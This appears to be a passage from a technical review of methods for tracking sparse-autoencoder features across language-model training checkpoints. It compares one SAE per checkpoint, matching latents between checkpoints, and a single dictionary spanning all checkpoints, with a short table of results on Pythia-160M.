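The simplest approach is to train a separate SAE for each checkpoint. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) does this for a 1.8-billion-parameter model at six checkpoints between steps 10 and 988,240. Each SAE has 32,768 latents, with 32 active at a time, so the number of active latents cannot show whether the model came to use more features at once.

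*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) goes further by matching latents between consecutive checkpoints, pairing those whose activations correlate most strongly on the same inputs, to estimate how many survive to the end of pretraining. However, a latent may vanish because the SAE is unstable, even though the host still represents the feature. The main SAEs trained for 4,000 steps with batches of 64. If each batch contained 64 activations, they trained on 256,000 in total, about a twentieth of the smallest sample that Ghosh and colleagues used. Even with that larger sample, most latents did not match those from a full training run. The study includes a control with more data and more steps. Fitting two SAEs to the same checkpoint from different seeds would also help, because any latents that fail to match between them cannot reflect a change in the host.

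*Learning to Read Out* (2026) compares three approaches on the output matrix of Pythia-160M:

| Approach | Result |
|---|---|
| One SAE trained on the final checkpoint | Fits the final matrix but fails on early ones |
| 32 SAEs, one per checkpoint | Each fits its own checkpoint, with many more active latents |
| One dictionary spanning all checkpoints | Fits early and late checkpoints with the same set of latents |

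The spanning dictionary has a separate encoder and decoder for every checkpoint, so it needs many more parameters. But latent 500, for example, refers to the same feature at every checkpoint, so the researcher doesn't have to match latents afterwards.

Bereska and colleagues suggest training a joint SAE of this kind on ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The same method could work equally well for language models trained with different amounts of weight decay. Each feature would have one decoder direction per model, so a researcher could measure the angle between the "December" and "Christmas" directions in each model and see whether stronger decay had brought them closer together.
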